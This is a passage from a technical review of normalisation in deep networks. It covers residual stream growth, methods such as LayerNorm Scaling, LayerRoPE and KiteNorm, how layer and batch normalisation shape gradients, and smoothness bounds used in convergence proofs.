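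Over longer training, middle-sized coordinates shrink and the largest few stand out more. The ratio of the largest coordinate to the median can keep rising even while the largest shrinks, when the median shrinks faster. A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence that activations are still growing.

### Evidence against suppressing growth

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested LayerNorm Scaling with much longer training. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. The method lowered the smaller model's held-out loss from 2.18 to 2.16, but the larger model's loss went from 1.96 to 1.97.

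LayerNorm Scaling didn't improve the use of depth at either model size. Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter at every layer to read off the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Models with LayerNorm Scaling reached their final predictions at earlier layers than standard models, so their last layers did less. A separate score of how much computation happens late in the network was also lower. The larger model's score still rose from 34.8 to 44.4 per cent on a set of simple reasoning tasks, but fell from 13.8 to 11.0 on maths word problems.

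Kapl and colleagues did improve the use of depth, by starting with shallow models and repeatedly inserting copies of their middle layers during training. In the resulting models, accuracy on a variable-assignment task kept rising up to the last layer, whereas a standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The better of two versions scored 47.3 on the reasoning tasks and matched the standard model's held-out loss. The training procedure can therefore change how much late layers contribute without changing normalisation.

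Weak late layers may also have a cause unrelated to activation size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to many layers doing similar work and averaging out one another's errors. Removing one such layer would do little damage, even if the group is useful.

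Srivastava and Kanan go further and argue that growth is useful. They interpret the steady change in gains across layers as a code for depth, from which a block can tell where it is in the network. Their method, LayerRoPE, builds this code in. Blocks share one vector of gains for their inputs and another for their outputs, separately for attention and perceptrons. In layer ℓ, counting from 0, the method multiplies the shared gains by

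eᵅ(ℓ + 1)ᵝ

and rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that also depends on ℓ. The numbers α and β are learned.

In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, LayerRoPE learned to scale down each block's input and scale up its output. The variance of the residual stream was 4 to 100 times that of the ordinary pre-norm model. LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and it matched the largest pre-norm model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the step size separately for each method, except for the largest models, where they extrapolated it.

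In narrow models with up to 512 layers, peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and pre-norm stopped improving after 256. LayerRoPE improved almost steadily to 512 layers and had the lowest loss, though the deepest result comes from a single run.

These results show that a model can train well with a large residual stream. They don't show that the size itself helps, because LayerRoPE also changes the inputs to blocks, ties gains together across layers and adds the rotation. Its effect on inputs resembles that of LayerNorm Scaling, since with α = 0 and β = −1/2 the factor is exactly 1/√(ℓ + 1).

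### Attempts to control growth

Figliolia and Millidge think growth does weaken late layers, and they identify a problem that larger gains can't solve. Pre-norm removes the size of each token's stream from the block's input, so the block can match the stream's average size but not its size for each token. Suppose two tokens have streams that point the same way, one with RMS 10 and the other with RMS 100. The perceptron treats each token separately, so it writes the same vector to both. If that vector has RMS 10 and is orthogonal to the streams, it turns the first by 45 degrees and the second by about 6.

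The norm-agnostic residual network stores the stream's size separately from its direction. It removes the part of each block's output that points along the stream and rescales the rest to norm √d. It then multiplies the result by a learned limit α and a number m between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Since the normalised stream also has norm √d, the block turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is αm, however large the stream is. With αm = 1/8, the angle is about 7 degrees in every layer.

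A simpler version, which only multiplied each output by the stream's current size, was unstable. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely in the same direction as the stream, so each block multiplied the stream's size and the growth compounded. In the final design, the norms were up to 120 times smaller than in a standard model. Training loss also improved, most in the deepest models.

*KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) returns to post-norm, which bounds the stream after each addition but still lets the sum entering the normalisation grow. To limit this growth, KiteNorm scales down each block's output before the addition and adds a penalty to the loss when the variance of the sum exceeds 1. For example, a variance of 4 at every position adds 3 to the loss. KiteNorm also normalises each block's input and replaces each vector of gains with a single learned number.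 Without the penalty, training started out stable but later became unstable, which suggests that controlling the variance matters for this design.

Trochelmann and colleagues tuned the step size for each method and trained with three seeds. KiteNorm's best run reached a perplexity of 19.08, compared with 19.83 for LayerNorm Scaling, 20.24 for pre-norm and 21.37 for peri-norm. KiteNorm's worst run, at 19.16, was better than the best run of every other method.

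### How far the experiments are comparable

Four of these studies compared LayerNorm Scaling with pre-norm. Lower is better on every measure in the table, but the numbers are comparable only within a row because the training and test texts differ between rows.

| Experiment | Training tokens per parameter | Measure | Pre-norm | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 9 | Perplexity | 17.02 | 15.71 |
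| Trochelmann and colleagues | 20 | Perplexity | 20.24 | 19.83 |
| Srivastava and Kanan, 1.3 billion parameters | about 80 | Perplexity on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| Kapl and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 235 | Loss | 1.96 | 1.97 |

The benefit disappears only in the row with the most training per parameter. It may fade as training goes on, but the rows also differ in data and model design. Sun and colleagues also used the same step size for every method, which may have favoured some methods. The two studies that tuned each method separately still found a benefit.

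Studies disagree more sharply about peri-norm. Kim and colleagues found it better than pre-norm, as did Srivastava and Kanan, but Trochelmann and colleagues found it worse. Their pre-norm models used GPT-2's version of scaled initialisation, which closely resembles the one that helped in Sun and colleagues' tests, so their baseline may have been stronger.

None of these studies compares LayerRoPE, norm-agnostic networks and KiteNorm with one another, and each method changes several things at once. The size of the stream alone isn't enough to determine which is best. Normalisation cancels any factor common to the whole stream, so a pre-norm network's predictions depend on the size and direction of each block's output relative to the stream it joins. LayerRoPE and norm-agnostic networks both adjust this relationship, although one enlarges the stream and the other keeps it small.

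## What normalisation does to gradients on the way back

Normalisation fixes the size of a layer's forward signal. Training also depends on the gradient, which reaches a layer after passing through the Jacobians of all later layers, including those of the normalisations. The bounds on activations do not limit the gradient, and whether it grows or shrinks depends on the kind of normalisation, its position and the weights.

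### The Jacobian of layer normalisation

Leave out the gain, bias and stabiliser for now. Let σ be the standard deviation of the input's d features and z the normalised output. If the input changes by a small vector u, subtracting the mean removes the average of u. The change also alters σ, which rescales the whole output. Together these two effects give the Jacobian

J = (1/σ)(I − zzᵀ/d)(I − 11ᵀ/d),

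where I is the identity matrix and 1 the vector of ones. The right-hand bracket deletes the part of u that shifts all features equally, and the left-hand bracket deletes the part that points along z. Neither part can matter, because layer normalisation gives the same output when all features shift together or when all deviations from the mean grow in proportion. For RMSNorm, the right-hand bracket disappears and the RMS replaces σ.

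Because J is symmetric, backpropagation removes the same two components from the gradient and divides by the same σ. For example, the input (100, 0, 0, 0) has σ = 43.3. If the output gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0), the input gradient is (0, 0.0154, −0.0077, −0.0077). If the output gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0), the input gradient is exactly zero, since raising the first feature from 100 to 101 doesn't change the output.

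Deleting a component never lengthens a vector, so J can enlarge a gradient by at most a factor of 1/σ. If the input's standard deviation is 0.01, J can enlarge the gradient a hundredfold, and if it is 100, J shrinks the gradient at least a hundredfold. With a stabiliser ε and variance v, the limit is 1/√(v + ε), as Than proved. Trochelmann and colleagues include the gains, which multiply the limit by the largest absolute gain. The stabiliser also lets through a little of the gradient along z, because that component is multiplied by ε/(v + ε) instead of zero.

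In the forward pass, normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so the result always has the same size. In the backward pass, it divides the gradient by the size of the forward vector rather than by the gradient's own size. A gradient that is already too large therefore stays too large, and the factors from successive layers can compound.

### Batch normalisation mixes the gradients of different examples

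For batch normalisation, Chiley and colleagues derive the same formula with the m values of one feature across the batch in place of the d features of one example. The derivative of example j's output with respect to example i's input is

(1/σ)(δᵢⱼ − 1/m − zᵢzⱼ/m),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Every example's output thus depends on every example's input.

If a batch is 2, 4, 6, 8 and the loss depends only on the first example's output, with slope 1, the gradients with respect to the four inputs are 0.13, −0.18, −0.04 and 0.09. The second input's gradient is larger in magnitude than the first's, even though the second output does not affect the loss.

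This coupling biases the gradient. Chiley and colleagues compared gradients from small batches with the gradient over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using a small convolutional network with fixed random weights. At moderate batch sizes the bias exceeded 10 degrees, and averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove it. The batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly different loss, in which each random batch uses its own mean and variance. A convergence theorem that assumes unbiased noise therefore applies to that loss, not to the loss of a network that uses whole-dataset statistics.

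### Exploding gradients with constant activations

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, analysed the product of many of these Jacobians. They studied fully connected networks at initialisation, with independent normal weights, gains of 1, and no residual connections, biases or stabiliser. Their theory assumes infinitely wide layers and requires at least four examples per batch. It also makes the common simplifying assumption that the backward pass uses a fresh, independent copy of the random weights. The predictions matched simulations of networks 1,000 units wide.

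With ReLU, the mean squared activation in these networks is ½ at every depth. But if the batch is large, the squared norm of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), about 1.467, for every layer it passes back through.

A short calculation gives this rate. After batch normalisation, a feature's values across a large batch are close to standard normal. ReLU turns them into values with mean square 1/2 and mean 1/√(2π), so their variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. A random matrix with weights of variance 1/n preserves this variance on average, and the next normalisation divides by its square root. In the backward pass, that division multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.341, or 2.93. The matrix preserves the squared gradient on average and ReLU blocks half of it, so each layer multiplies the squared gradient by 1.467.

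ReLU's outputs are never negative, so their mean across the batch is positive. Batch normalisation subtracts this shared mean and scales the remaining differences between examples up to unit variance, which makes the gradients grow too. Choosing a different weight variance doesn't help, because the batch standard deviation σ scales with the weights and cancels the change.

Smaller batches make the growth faster. The table applies the formulas of Yang and colleagues to ReLU networks and to networks with no nonlinearity.

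| Batch size | ReLU: growth of squared norm per layer | ReLU: growth of norm over 50 layers | Linear: growth of norm over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.7 trillion | 34 million |
| 32 | 1.52 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Very large | 1.467 | 14,500 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues proved that gradients explode in batch-normalised networks if the nonlinearity makes deep layers give all examples the same norm and all pairs of examples the same angle. In simulations, most common nonlinearities behaved this way. Gradients grow most slowly in the linear network. The result contradicts Ioffe and Szegedy's conjecture that batch normalisation might bring the singular values of layer Jacobians close to 1.

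Yang and colleagues also illustrated the sensitivity by passing two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a linear batch-normalised network. The outputs for the two batches became less alike with depth.

Residual connections largely avoid the problem. In De and Smith's residual networks, the variance of the residual stream rises steadily with depth, so each normalisation divides its block's gradient by a larger number, while the skip connection passes the gradient on unchanged. A similar calculation then shows the gradient growing by a factor of roughly ten over 50 blocks. The explosion in networks without skip connections therefore does not contradict Bjorck and colleagues' result, since the 110-layer network they trained at a large step size was residual.

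### The effect of the first training step

Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 384 on MNIST at many depths and batch sizes to see how far the gradient explosion limits training. Networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train at any batch size. This depth limit was nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each gradient coordinate by its recent size. The limit was close to 16 divided by the logarithm of the per-layer growth factor, which is about 42 layers for large batches.

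Networks with 10 to 50 layers did train, although their gradients also exploded at first. Yang and colleagues recorded the first ten training steps and found that a single step made the gradients of different layers far more similar in size. The earliest layers have the largest gradients, so the first step enlarges their weights most. The normalisation after these layers cancels the larger scale in the forward pass, but it divides their gradients by that scale in later steps.

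In deeper networks, the correction goes too far. The gradients explode at initialisation, but after one step they vanish in the earliest layers, becoming so small relative to the weights that these layers hardly change again. Yang and colleagues think this is the main reason, apart from numerical overflow, why training fails beyond 50 layers.

Three changes made it possible to train deeper networks. Lowering the gain before tanh or raising the bias before ReLU kept most values in a nearly straight part of the curve and slowed gradient growth. Setting the stabiliser close to 1, about 100,000 times its usual value, stopped the gradient explosion but also weakened the normalisation.

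### A batch-normalised network without explosion

Meterez, Immer and colleagues showed in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) that batch normalisation does not always make gradients explode. They replaced the usual random weights with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Their network has no nonlinearity and uses a batch size equal to its width d. It normalises each feature by dividing it by the feature's size over the batch, without subtracting the mean.

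The proof relies on batch normalisation's tendency to make examples orthogonal. Suppose two examples have the features (2, 1) and (2, −1). They point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.6, because they share a large first feature. The first feature has RMS 2 over the batch and the second has RMS 1. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the first feature and gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

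One layer rarely makes the examples fully orthogonal, because the features seldom align so closely with what the examples share. But the next orthogonal matrix mixes the features, which makes their sizes unequal again, and the next normalisation then brings the examples closer to orthogonal. Once the examples are orthogonal and equally long, the matrix leaves all features the same size, so normalisation changes nothing further.

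Meterez and colleagues measure the remaining distance from this state by the isometry gap. If the columns of X are the examples, it is

φ(X) = −log(det(XᵀX)^(1/d) / (tr(XᵀX)/d)),

which compares the geometric and arithmetic means of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, with means 4 and 5, so the gap is log(5/4), or 0.22. It is zero for orthogonal examples of equal length and infinite for linearly dependent ones. Meterez and colleagues proved that the expected gap shrinks exponentially with depth if it starts finite.

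The bound on gradients follows from this. The orthogonal matrices leave the gradient's length alone, so only the normalisations can enlarge it, and the logarithm of each enlargement is at most proportional to the isometry gap at that layer. Since the gaps shrink exponentially, their sum stays finite however many layers there are. For a loss with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the result is

E[log ‖gradient of layer ℓ‖] ≤ Cd⁵(φ(X₀)³ + 1),

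where X₀ is the input batch and C a constant. The right-hand side doesn't contain the depth.

The constant is too large to predict actual gradients. At width 100, d⁵ is ten billion, and it bounds the logarithm of gradient size. Because the bound is on the average logarithm, it also allows rare, very large gradients and doesn't exclude vanishing ones. In measurements on CIFAR-10, gradients stayed roughly constant with depth under orthogonal weights and grew exponentially under Gaussian weights.

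The inputs in a batch must be linearly independent for the gradients to stay bounded. When a batch contained the same image twice, the gradients exploded. The network maps two identical inputs to identical outputs, but if the inputs differ even slightly, a deep enough network makes the outputs perpendicular. A tiny change in the input therefore causes a large change in the output. Meterez and colleagues checked batches from four standard image datasets and found that most were linearly independent.

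Nonlinearities disturb the orthogonality at every layer, so the theorem does not cover ordinary networks. Meterez and colleagues therefore made the nonlinearities closer to linear with depth, by applying tanh or sine to αx with a smaller α at each successive layer. With the right schedule for α, gradients stayed bounded in experiments, and plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10 reached similar accuracy in similar time at different depths. In a 1,000-layer tanh network, the middle layers' weights stayed almost orthogonal during training, even though their gradients were not negligible.

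### Post-norm and pre-norm gradients

Layer normalisation treats each vector separately, so it can't remove what several vectors share. In Transformers, this allows rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become almost identical. How much this harms the gradients depends on where the normalisation is placed.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared post-norm with pre-norm at initialisation. They used a simplified model in which attention averages all tokens equally. Under post-norm, the sum entering the last normalisation has a mean square of 1.5 at any depth. Under pre-norm, the stream's mean square after L layers lies between 1 + L/2 and 1 + 3L/2, and the final normalisation divides the gradient by its square root. For the last perceptron's output matrix, they proved bounds on the gradient norm proportional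 to

- d√(ln d) under post-norm
- d√(ln d/L) under pre-norm.

Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that post-norm gradients are large, but measurements supported the difference. As translation models grew from 6 to 14 layers in each of the encoder and decoder, the last layer's gradient norm stayed near 1.6 under post-norm and fell under pre-norm.

Xiong and colleagues used this to explain why post-norm needs warm-up, the practice of starting with a tiny step size and increasing it gradually. On German-to-English translation with the optimiser Adam, a post-norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. With a warm-up of 500 steps instead of 4,000, it scored 31.16 at one step size and 2.77 at twice that size. Pre-norm reached about 34 with no warm-up, and it took 9 passes through the data to match what post-norm achieved in 15.

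### Why early layers lose their gradient under post-norm

Under post-norm, Xiong and colleagues also expected gradients to shrink on the way to earlier layers. Their preliminary analysis contains a factor of (2/3)^((L − l)/2) for layer l of L, which comes from dividing by √1.5 at each layer. Over 48 layers, this factor would be about 0.00006.

This factor counts only the normalisation after the perceptron. In the same model, the perceptron's own Jacobian multiplies the mean squared gradient by 3/2, which cancels the 2/3. More generally, *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* points out that pre-norm's gradient contains a term that reaches earlier layers unchanged, while under post-norm every term passes through the Jacobians of the normalisations. It adds that this difference alone doesn't bound the whole gradient in either case.

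With attention, gradients vanish when the tokens are nearly identical but their backward signals point in different directions. The average of nearly identical tokens is as long as each token, so adding it doubles the mean square, and normalisation then halves the squared gradient. On the way back, attention averages the tokens' backward signals. When these point in different directions, their average is short and makes up for little of the reduction.

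Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, traced such a failure in 48-layer language models with about 180 million parameters. They measured token similarity as the squared norm of the mean token vector divided by the tokens' mean squared norm, which is 1 when all tokens are identical. At initialisation, attention in a language model roughly averages each token with all earlier ones, which raises the similarity from layer to layer. When Wang and colleagues subtracted this averaging part, most of the rise disappeared. Similarity also rises in pre-norm models, but more slowly, because the growing residual stream makes each attention output relatively smaller.

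The post-norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps with a maximum step size of 0.0006, but collapsed at about step 2,644 with 0.0008. The sums entering the normalisations grew sharply, so the normalisations divided the gradient by larger numbers. The blocks' own Jacobians partly offset this by enlarging the gradient by a factor of up to 2.5, but in most layers the gradient still shrank. Within ten steps, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, which left little signal to make the tokens different again.

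After collapse, the loss stayed near that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token according to its overall frequency. Wang and colleagues proved that gradients shrink geometrically towards earlier layers when the tokens are exactly identical and the division outweighs the blocks' contribution. Their theory doesn't explain what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

### Later repairs, and limits of pre-norm

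Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, try to preserve the gradient by giving the skip connection more weight. They estimate that the gradient along post-norm's skip path falls as 2^(−L/2), where L now counts blocks, because each normalisation divides a sum of two equally large vectors by √2. (Like Xiong and colleagues' factor, this leaves out the gradient through the blocks.) Their design, KEEL, multiplies the stream by L before each addition and normalises each block's input. The skip path's factor over the whole network is then

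(L/√(L² + 1))^L,

which approaches 1 as L grows. At 1,000 blocks it is 0.9995, compared with about 10⁻¹⁵¹ for ordinary post-norm.

KEEL trained at depths of more than 1,000 blocks, and Chen and Wei report that it beat pre-norm at every depth they tested from 64 to 1,024. In Trochelmann and colleagues' 48-layer comparison, however, KEEL's best perplexity was 20.32, slightly worse than pre-norm's 20.24. They attribute KEEL's weakness partly to its lack of control over variance later in training. Their own KiteNorm weights the skip connection and the blocks in the same proportion as KEEL but also penalises variance. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, KiteNorm's final gradients varied slightly less across layers than pre-norm's. But they stress that their bound on the Jacobian only limits gradients from above, so it doesn't guarantee that gradients won't vanish.

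Xiong and colleagues' finding that pre-norm gradients are well behaved holds only at initialisation. Kan and colleagues note that pre-norm's hidden states can grow exponentially across layers and that this can make gradients explode. If training enlarges the later blocks' weights along with the residual stream, their Jacobians need not approach the identity with depth, and the gradient can grow as it is multiplied by each one.

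### Scale invariance and the growth of weights

Normalisation also affects gradients through the weights just before it. Let w be the weights that feed one batch-normalised feature, or the whole matrix in front of a layer normalisation, and ignore the stabiliser and any offsets. Multiplying w by a positive number c leaves the normalised output unchanged, so the loss satisfies

f(cw) = f(w).

Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇f(w) = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because moving along w changes only their length. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

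∇f(cw) = ∇f(w)/c,

so weights that are twice as long have half the gradient. Not every matrix in a normalised network has this property. In a pre-norm Transformer, the matrix that writes a block's output to the stream doesn't, because its size determines how much the block contributes. In a peri-norm Transformer it does.

A plain gradient step is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras it always lengthens the weights:

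‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + η²‖∇f(wₜ)‖².

Only the direction of w affects the output, so a gradient step changes the output only by turning w. For a small step with learning rate η, the angle of the turn is about η‖∇f(w)‖/‖w‖. The gradient norm is G/‖w‖, where G is the gradient norm at the same weights rescaled to length 1, so the angle is about ηG/‖w‖² and shrinks as the weights grow.

For example, suppose G stays at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the weights start with length 1. The first step turns them by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. After 10,000 steps their length is about 3.8, and each step turns them by 0.007 radians. In the long run, the angle at step t approaches 1/√(2t) whatever the step size, because a larger step size also lengthens the weights faster, which cancels its effect on the angle.

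The same arithmetic explains the sudden change that Yang and colleagues saw after one step. If weights of length 1 have a gradient of norm 1,000, a step with learning rate 0.1 makes them about 100 times longer. If G is still 1,000 in the new direction, the next gradient has norm 10, and the next step turns the weights by about 0.01 radians.

Weight decay stops the growth. Suppose each step also shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Their squared length then falls by about 2ηλ‖w‖² from decay and rises by η²‖∇f(w)‖² from the gradient. The two balance when

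‖w‖ = √(η/(2λ)) × ‖∇f(w)‖,

the equilibrium that Chiley and colleagues derive. At that length, each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, regardless of the size of the gradients.

For these weights, decay controls the effective step size. Chiley and colleagues conclude that it doesn't regularise the network by favouring simpler functions, since shorter weights compute the same function. They also point out that when a common rule raises the step size in proportion to the batch size, four times the step size only doubles the angle if λ stays fixed.

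The balance takes time to establish. In the example with G = 1, the length approaches equilibrium over roughly 1/(4ηλ) steps, or 5,000. If the step size then drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the angle first falls tenfold, to 0.001 radians, then rises to about 0.003 over the next 50,000 steps or so as the weights shrink. These calculations assume plain gradient descent. Adam and AdamW rescale each coordinate separately, so their steps need not be perpendicular to the weights.

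Scale invariance complicates convergence proofs because the gradient grows without limit as w approaches zero, so no finite smoothness constant holds for all weights. But without weight decay, plain gradient steps never shorten w, so w stays at least as far from zero as it started. Some convergence proofs for normalised networks use this fact.

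## From bounded activations to smoothness constants

Convergence proofs use bounds on activations because a layer's sensitivity to its weights is proportional to the size of its input. If a weight matrix multiplies a vector of norm 10, changing the matrix by 0.1 can change the output by as much as 1. Larger activations therefore make the loss more sensitive to the weights, which raises the smoothness constant L and lowers the maximum step size a proof allows. Roulet and Harchaoui turned this into an algorithm that computes an upper bound on L from a description of the network.

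### Three numbers carried through the layers

No finite L holds for all possible weights, so the algorithm assumes that each layer's weights, taken as one long vector, have norm at most R. The convergence theorem is therefore for projected gradient descent, which keeps training inside this region by scaling a layer's weights back to norm R whenever a step takes them beyond it.

For a fixed input, the algorithm computes three numbers for each layer t, and they hold for all weights in the region:

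- Mₜ, a bound on the norm of the layer's output
- Kₜ, a Lipschitz constant of that output with respect to all weights up to layer t
- Lₜ, a smoothness constant of the output with respect to the same weights.

M₀ is the norm of the input, while K₀ and L₀ are zero because no weights have acted yet.

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a function a with a(0) = 0. Let k be the Lipschitz constant of a, q its smoothness constant and c the largest norm its output can have, which may be infinite. Without offsets, the algorithm then amounts to

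Mₜ = min(c, kRMₜ₋₁)

Kₜ = k(RKₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁)

Lₜ = k(RLₜ₋₁ + 2Kₜ₋₁) + q(RKₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁)².

(The published algorithm has 2RMₜ₋₁ instead of RMₜ₋₁ in the first line, which is a looser bound.)

The second line is the chain rule. Earlier weights affect the output by changing the layer's input, and the weight matrix scales that change by a factor of at most R. The layer's own weights affect the output directly, in proportion to the input's norm, which is at most Mₜ₋₁. In the third line, the first part comes from multiplying the layer's weights by an input that depends on earlier weights, and the second part comes from the curvature of a.

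Normalisation changes the first line. If c is infinite, the output bound grows by a factor of kR at every layer. If batch normalisation is part of a, c is finite and Mₜ stops growing once it reaches c.

### Ten layers with and without batch normalisation

If R = 2, the input has norm 1 and each layer only multiplies by its weights (so k = 1, q = 0 and c is infinite), then the three numbers are 2ᵗ, t2ᵗ⁻¹ and t(t − 1)2ᵗ⁻².

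If we now add batch normalisation to every layer, for a batch of 16 examples with four features each, the squares of the 64 normalised values add up to at most 64, so c = 8. With a stabiliser of ε = 4, Roulet and Harchaoui derive the constants k = 1 and q = 1/8 for batch normalisation. This stabiliser is unrealistically large, but it leaves k unchanged, which makes the effect of the cap easy to see.

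| Layer | M without | M with | K without | K with | L without | L with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 80 | 72 | 160 | 1,154 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 5,120 | 2,552 | 23,040 | 1.6 million |

With batch normalisation, the output bound reaches 8 at the third layer and stays there. The Lipschitz constant K still roughly doubles at every layer, because each weight matrix can double any change in its input. After 50 layers, K is a tenth as large with normalisation as without it, but both values are above 10¹⁵.

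Batch normalisation worsens the smoothness constant. It is a curved function, so q is no longer zero, and the last term of the recursion adds Kₜ²/8 at every layer.

The final step is to include the loss. If its Lipschitz and smoothness constants with respect to the network's output are both 1, then L is at most L_D + K_D² for a network of D layers. For ten layers, this bound is 26 million without batch normalisation and 8.1 million with it. The smaller Lipschitz constant outweighs the added curvature, so the guaranteed number of steps falls by a factor of 3.2, although the permitted step size is still only about 10⁻⁷.

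### The constants for batch normalisation

For a batch of m examples with d features, Roulet and Harchaoui give these constants:

- an output bound of dm
- a Lipschitz constant of 2/√ε
- a smoothness constant of 2/(ε√m).

The output bound of dm is looser than it needs to be. As in the example above, the sum of squares limits the norm to √(dm). With d = 4,096 features and m = 128 examples, √(dm) is about 724, while dm is 524,288. The paper's own proof gives d√m, or about 46,000, which is also tighter than the stated bound.

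This excess doesn't compound with depth. Every contribution to K contains a single output bound, so an output bound that is 724 times too large makes K at most 724 times too large. L becomes at most 724² times too large.

The Lipschitz constant of 2/√ε is also loose, and this excess does compound across layers. The proof gives about 1.1/√ε, and the Jacobian of batch normalisation gives exactly 1/√ε. Using 2/√ε in 13 layers can inflate the result by a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192.

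### The VGG comparison

Roulet and Harchaoui applied the algorithm to VGG, an image classifier from 2014 with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They used a batch of 128 images, an input of norm 1 and weights of norm at most 1 in every layer. ReLU has no smoothness constant because of its kink, so they replaced it with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, with averaging. These changes altered the estimated Lipschitz constant by at most one part in 10,000.

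They then added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer. The estimates of both the Lipschitz constant and the smoothness constant improved with ε = 100 and got worse with ε = 0.01.

They reported only the direction of these changes, but the constant 2/√ε indicates how large the effect can be. It is 0.2 when ε = 100 and 20 when ε = 0.01. A change in the first layer's weights passes through 13 normalisations, which together contribute a factor of 0.2¹³ (about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰) in the first case and 20¹³ (about 8 × 10¹⁶) in the second. A change in the last convolutional layer's weights passes through only one normalisation, so raising ε to 100 improves the estimate for the whole network far less than the factor of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ would imply.

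The next table extends the calculation to other stabilisers. The last column gives the standard deviation, after normalisation, of a feature whose standard deviation was 1 before it.

| Stabiliser ε | 2/√ε | Product over 13 layers | Output standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 8,192 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 632 | 3 × 10³⁶ | 1.00 |

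A layer with ε = 100 hardly normalises, because it does little more than divide by ten. It turns a standard deviation of 1 into 0.10 and a standard deviation of 2 into 0.20. A common stabiliser such as ε = 10⁻⁵ does standardise the features, but the worst-case product is then about 3 × 10³², even with the smaller, exact constant 1/√ε. Yang and colleagues met the same trade-off with a stabiliser close to 1.

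The improvement at ε = 100 comes entirely from multiplying by 0.2. Roulet and Harchaoui attribute it to the cap on each layer's output, but with their constants the cap has no effect in this case. For VGG's 3 × 3 filters, the uncapped output bound stays below 140,000 in every convolutional layer, while the cap, dm, is never below 3.2 million. A tighter cap of √(dm) would take effect in some layers.

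The worst-case products assume that features have almost no variance before each normalisation. The constant at variance v is only 1/√(v + ε), so the product for a real network depends heavily on its feature variances.

### A comparison at the same weights

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, compared networks with and without batch normalisation at given weights instead of in the worst case. At the time, the usual explanation for batch normalisation's success was Ioffe and Szegedy's idea that it kept the distribution of each layer's inputs stable during training. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after every batch normalisation and changed the noise's distribution at each step. The network trained almost as well as before, although its layers' inputs were less stable than in a network without normalisation.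 The same noise stopped an unnormalised network from training at all.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Their first theorem inserts one batch normalisation after one fully connected layer, leaves all the weights unchanged and treats the gain γ and the bias as constants. For one feature, let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's m outputs, one for each example. Let z be the normalised values and σ their standard deviation before normalisation. With batch normalisation, the squared norm of the gradient with respect to the same m outputs is at most

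(γ²/σ²)(‖g‖² − (1·g)²/m − (z·g)²/m),

where 1·g is the sum of the coordinates of g. The two subtracted terms correspond to the components that the Jacobian of batch normalisation deletes. For example, if the batch is 2, 4, 6, 8 and g = (1, 0, 0, 0), they are 0.25 and 0.45. With γ = σ, the squared norm falls from 1 to 0.30.

The comparison assumes that the later layers send back the same g in both networks. Otherwise the inequality can fail, because the loss could be flat at the original outputs and steep at the normalised ones. The assumption holds when the gain and bias restore the original outputs, but this requires γ = σ. The factor γ²/σ² is then 1, so only the subtraction helps.

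Santurkar and colleagues argue that the subtraction matters in practice because gradients often have a non-zero mean over the batch and correlate with the activations. If g pointed in a random direction, the subtraction would remove only 2/m of its squared norm on average, or 1.6 per cent for a batch of 128.

Santurkar and colleagues' second theorem concerns how fast the gradient changes. It treats the loss as a function of the layer's outputs and bounds its curvature along the gradient. The bound is lower with batch normalisation if neither this curvature nor z·g is negative. The curvature condition holds for piecewise-linear nonlinearities and a convex final loss. This result is much weaker than a bound on L, which has to cover every direction and every point in a region. They themselves say that one shouldn't expect a finite smoothness constant for all weights.

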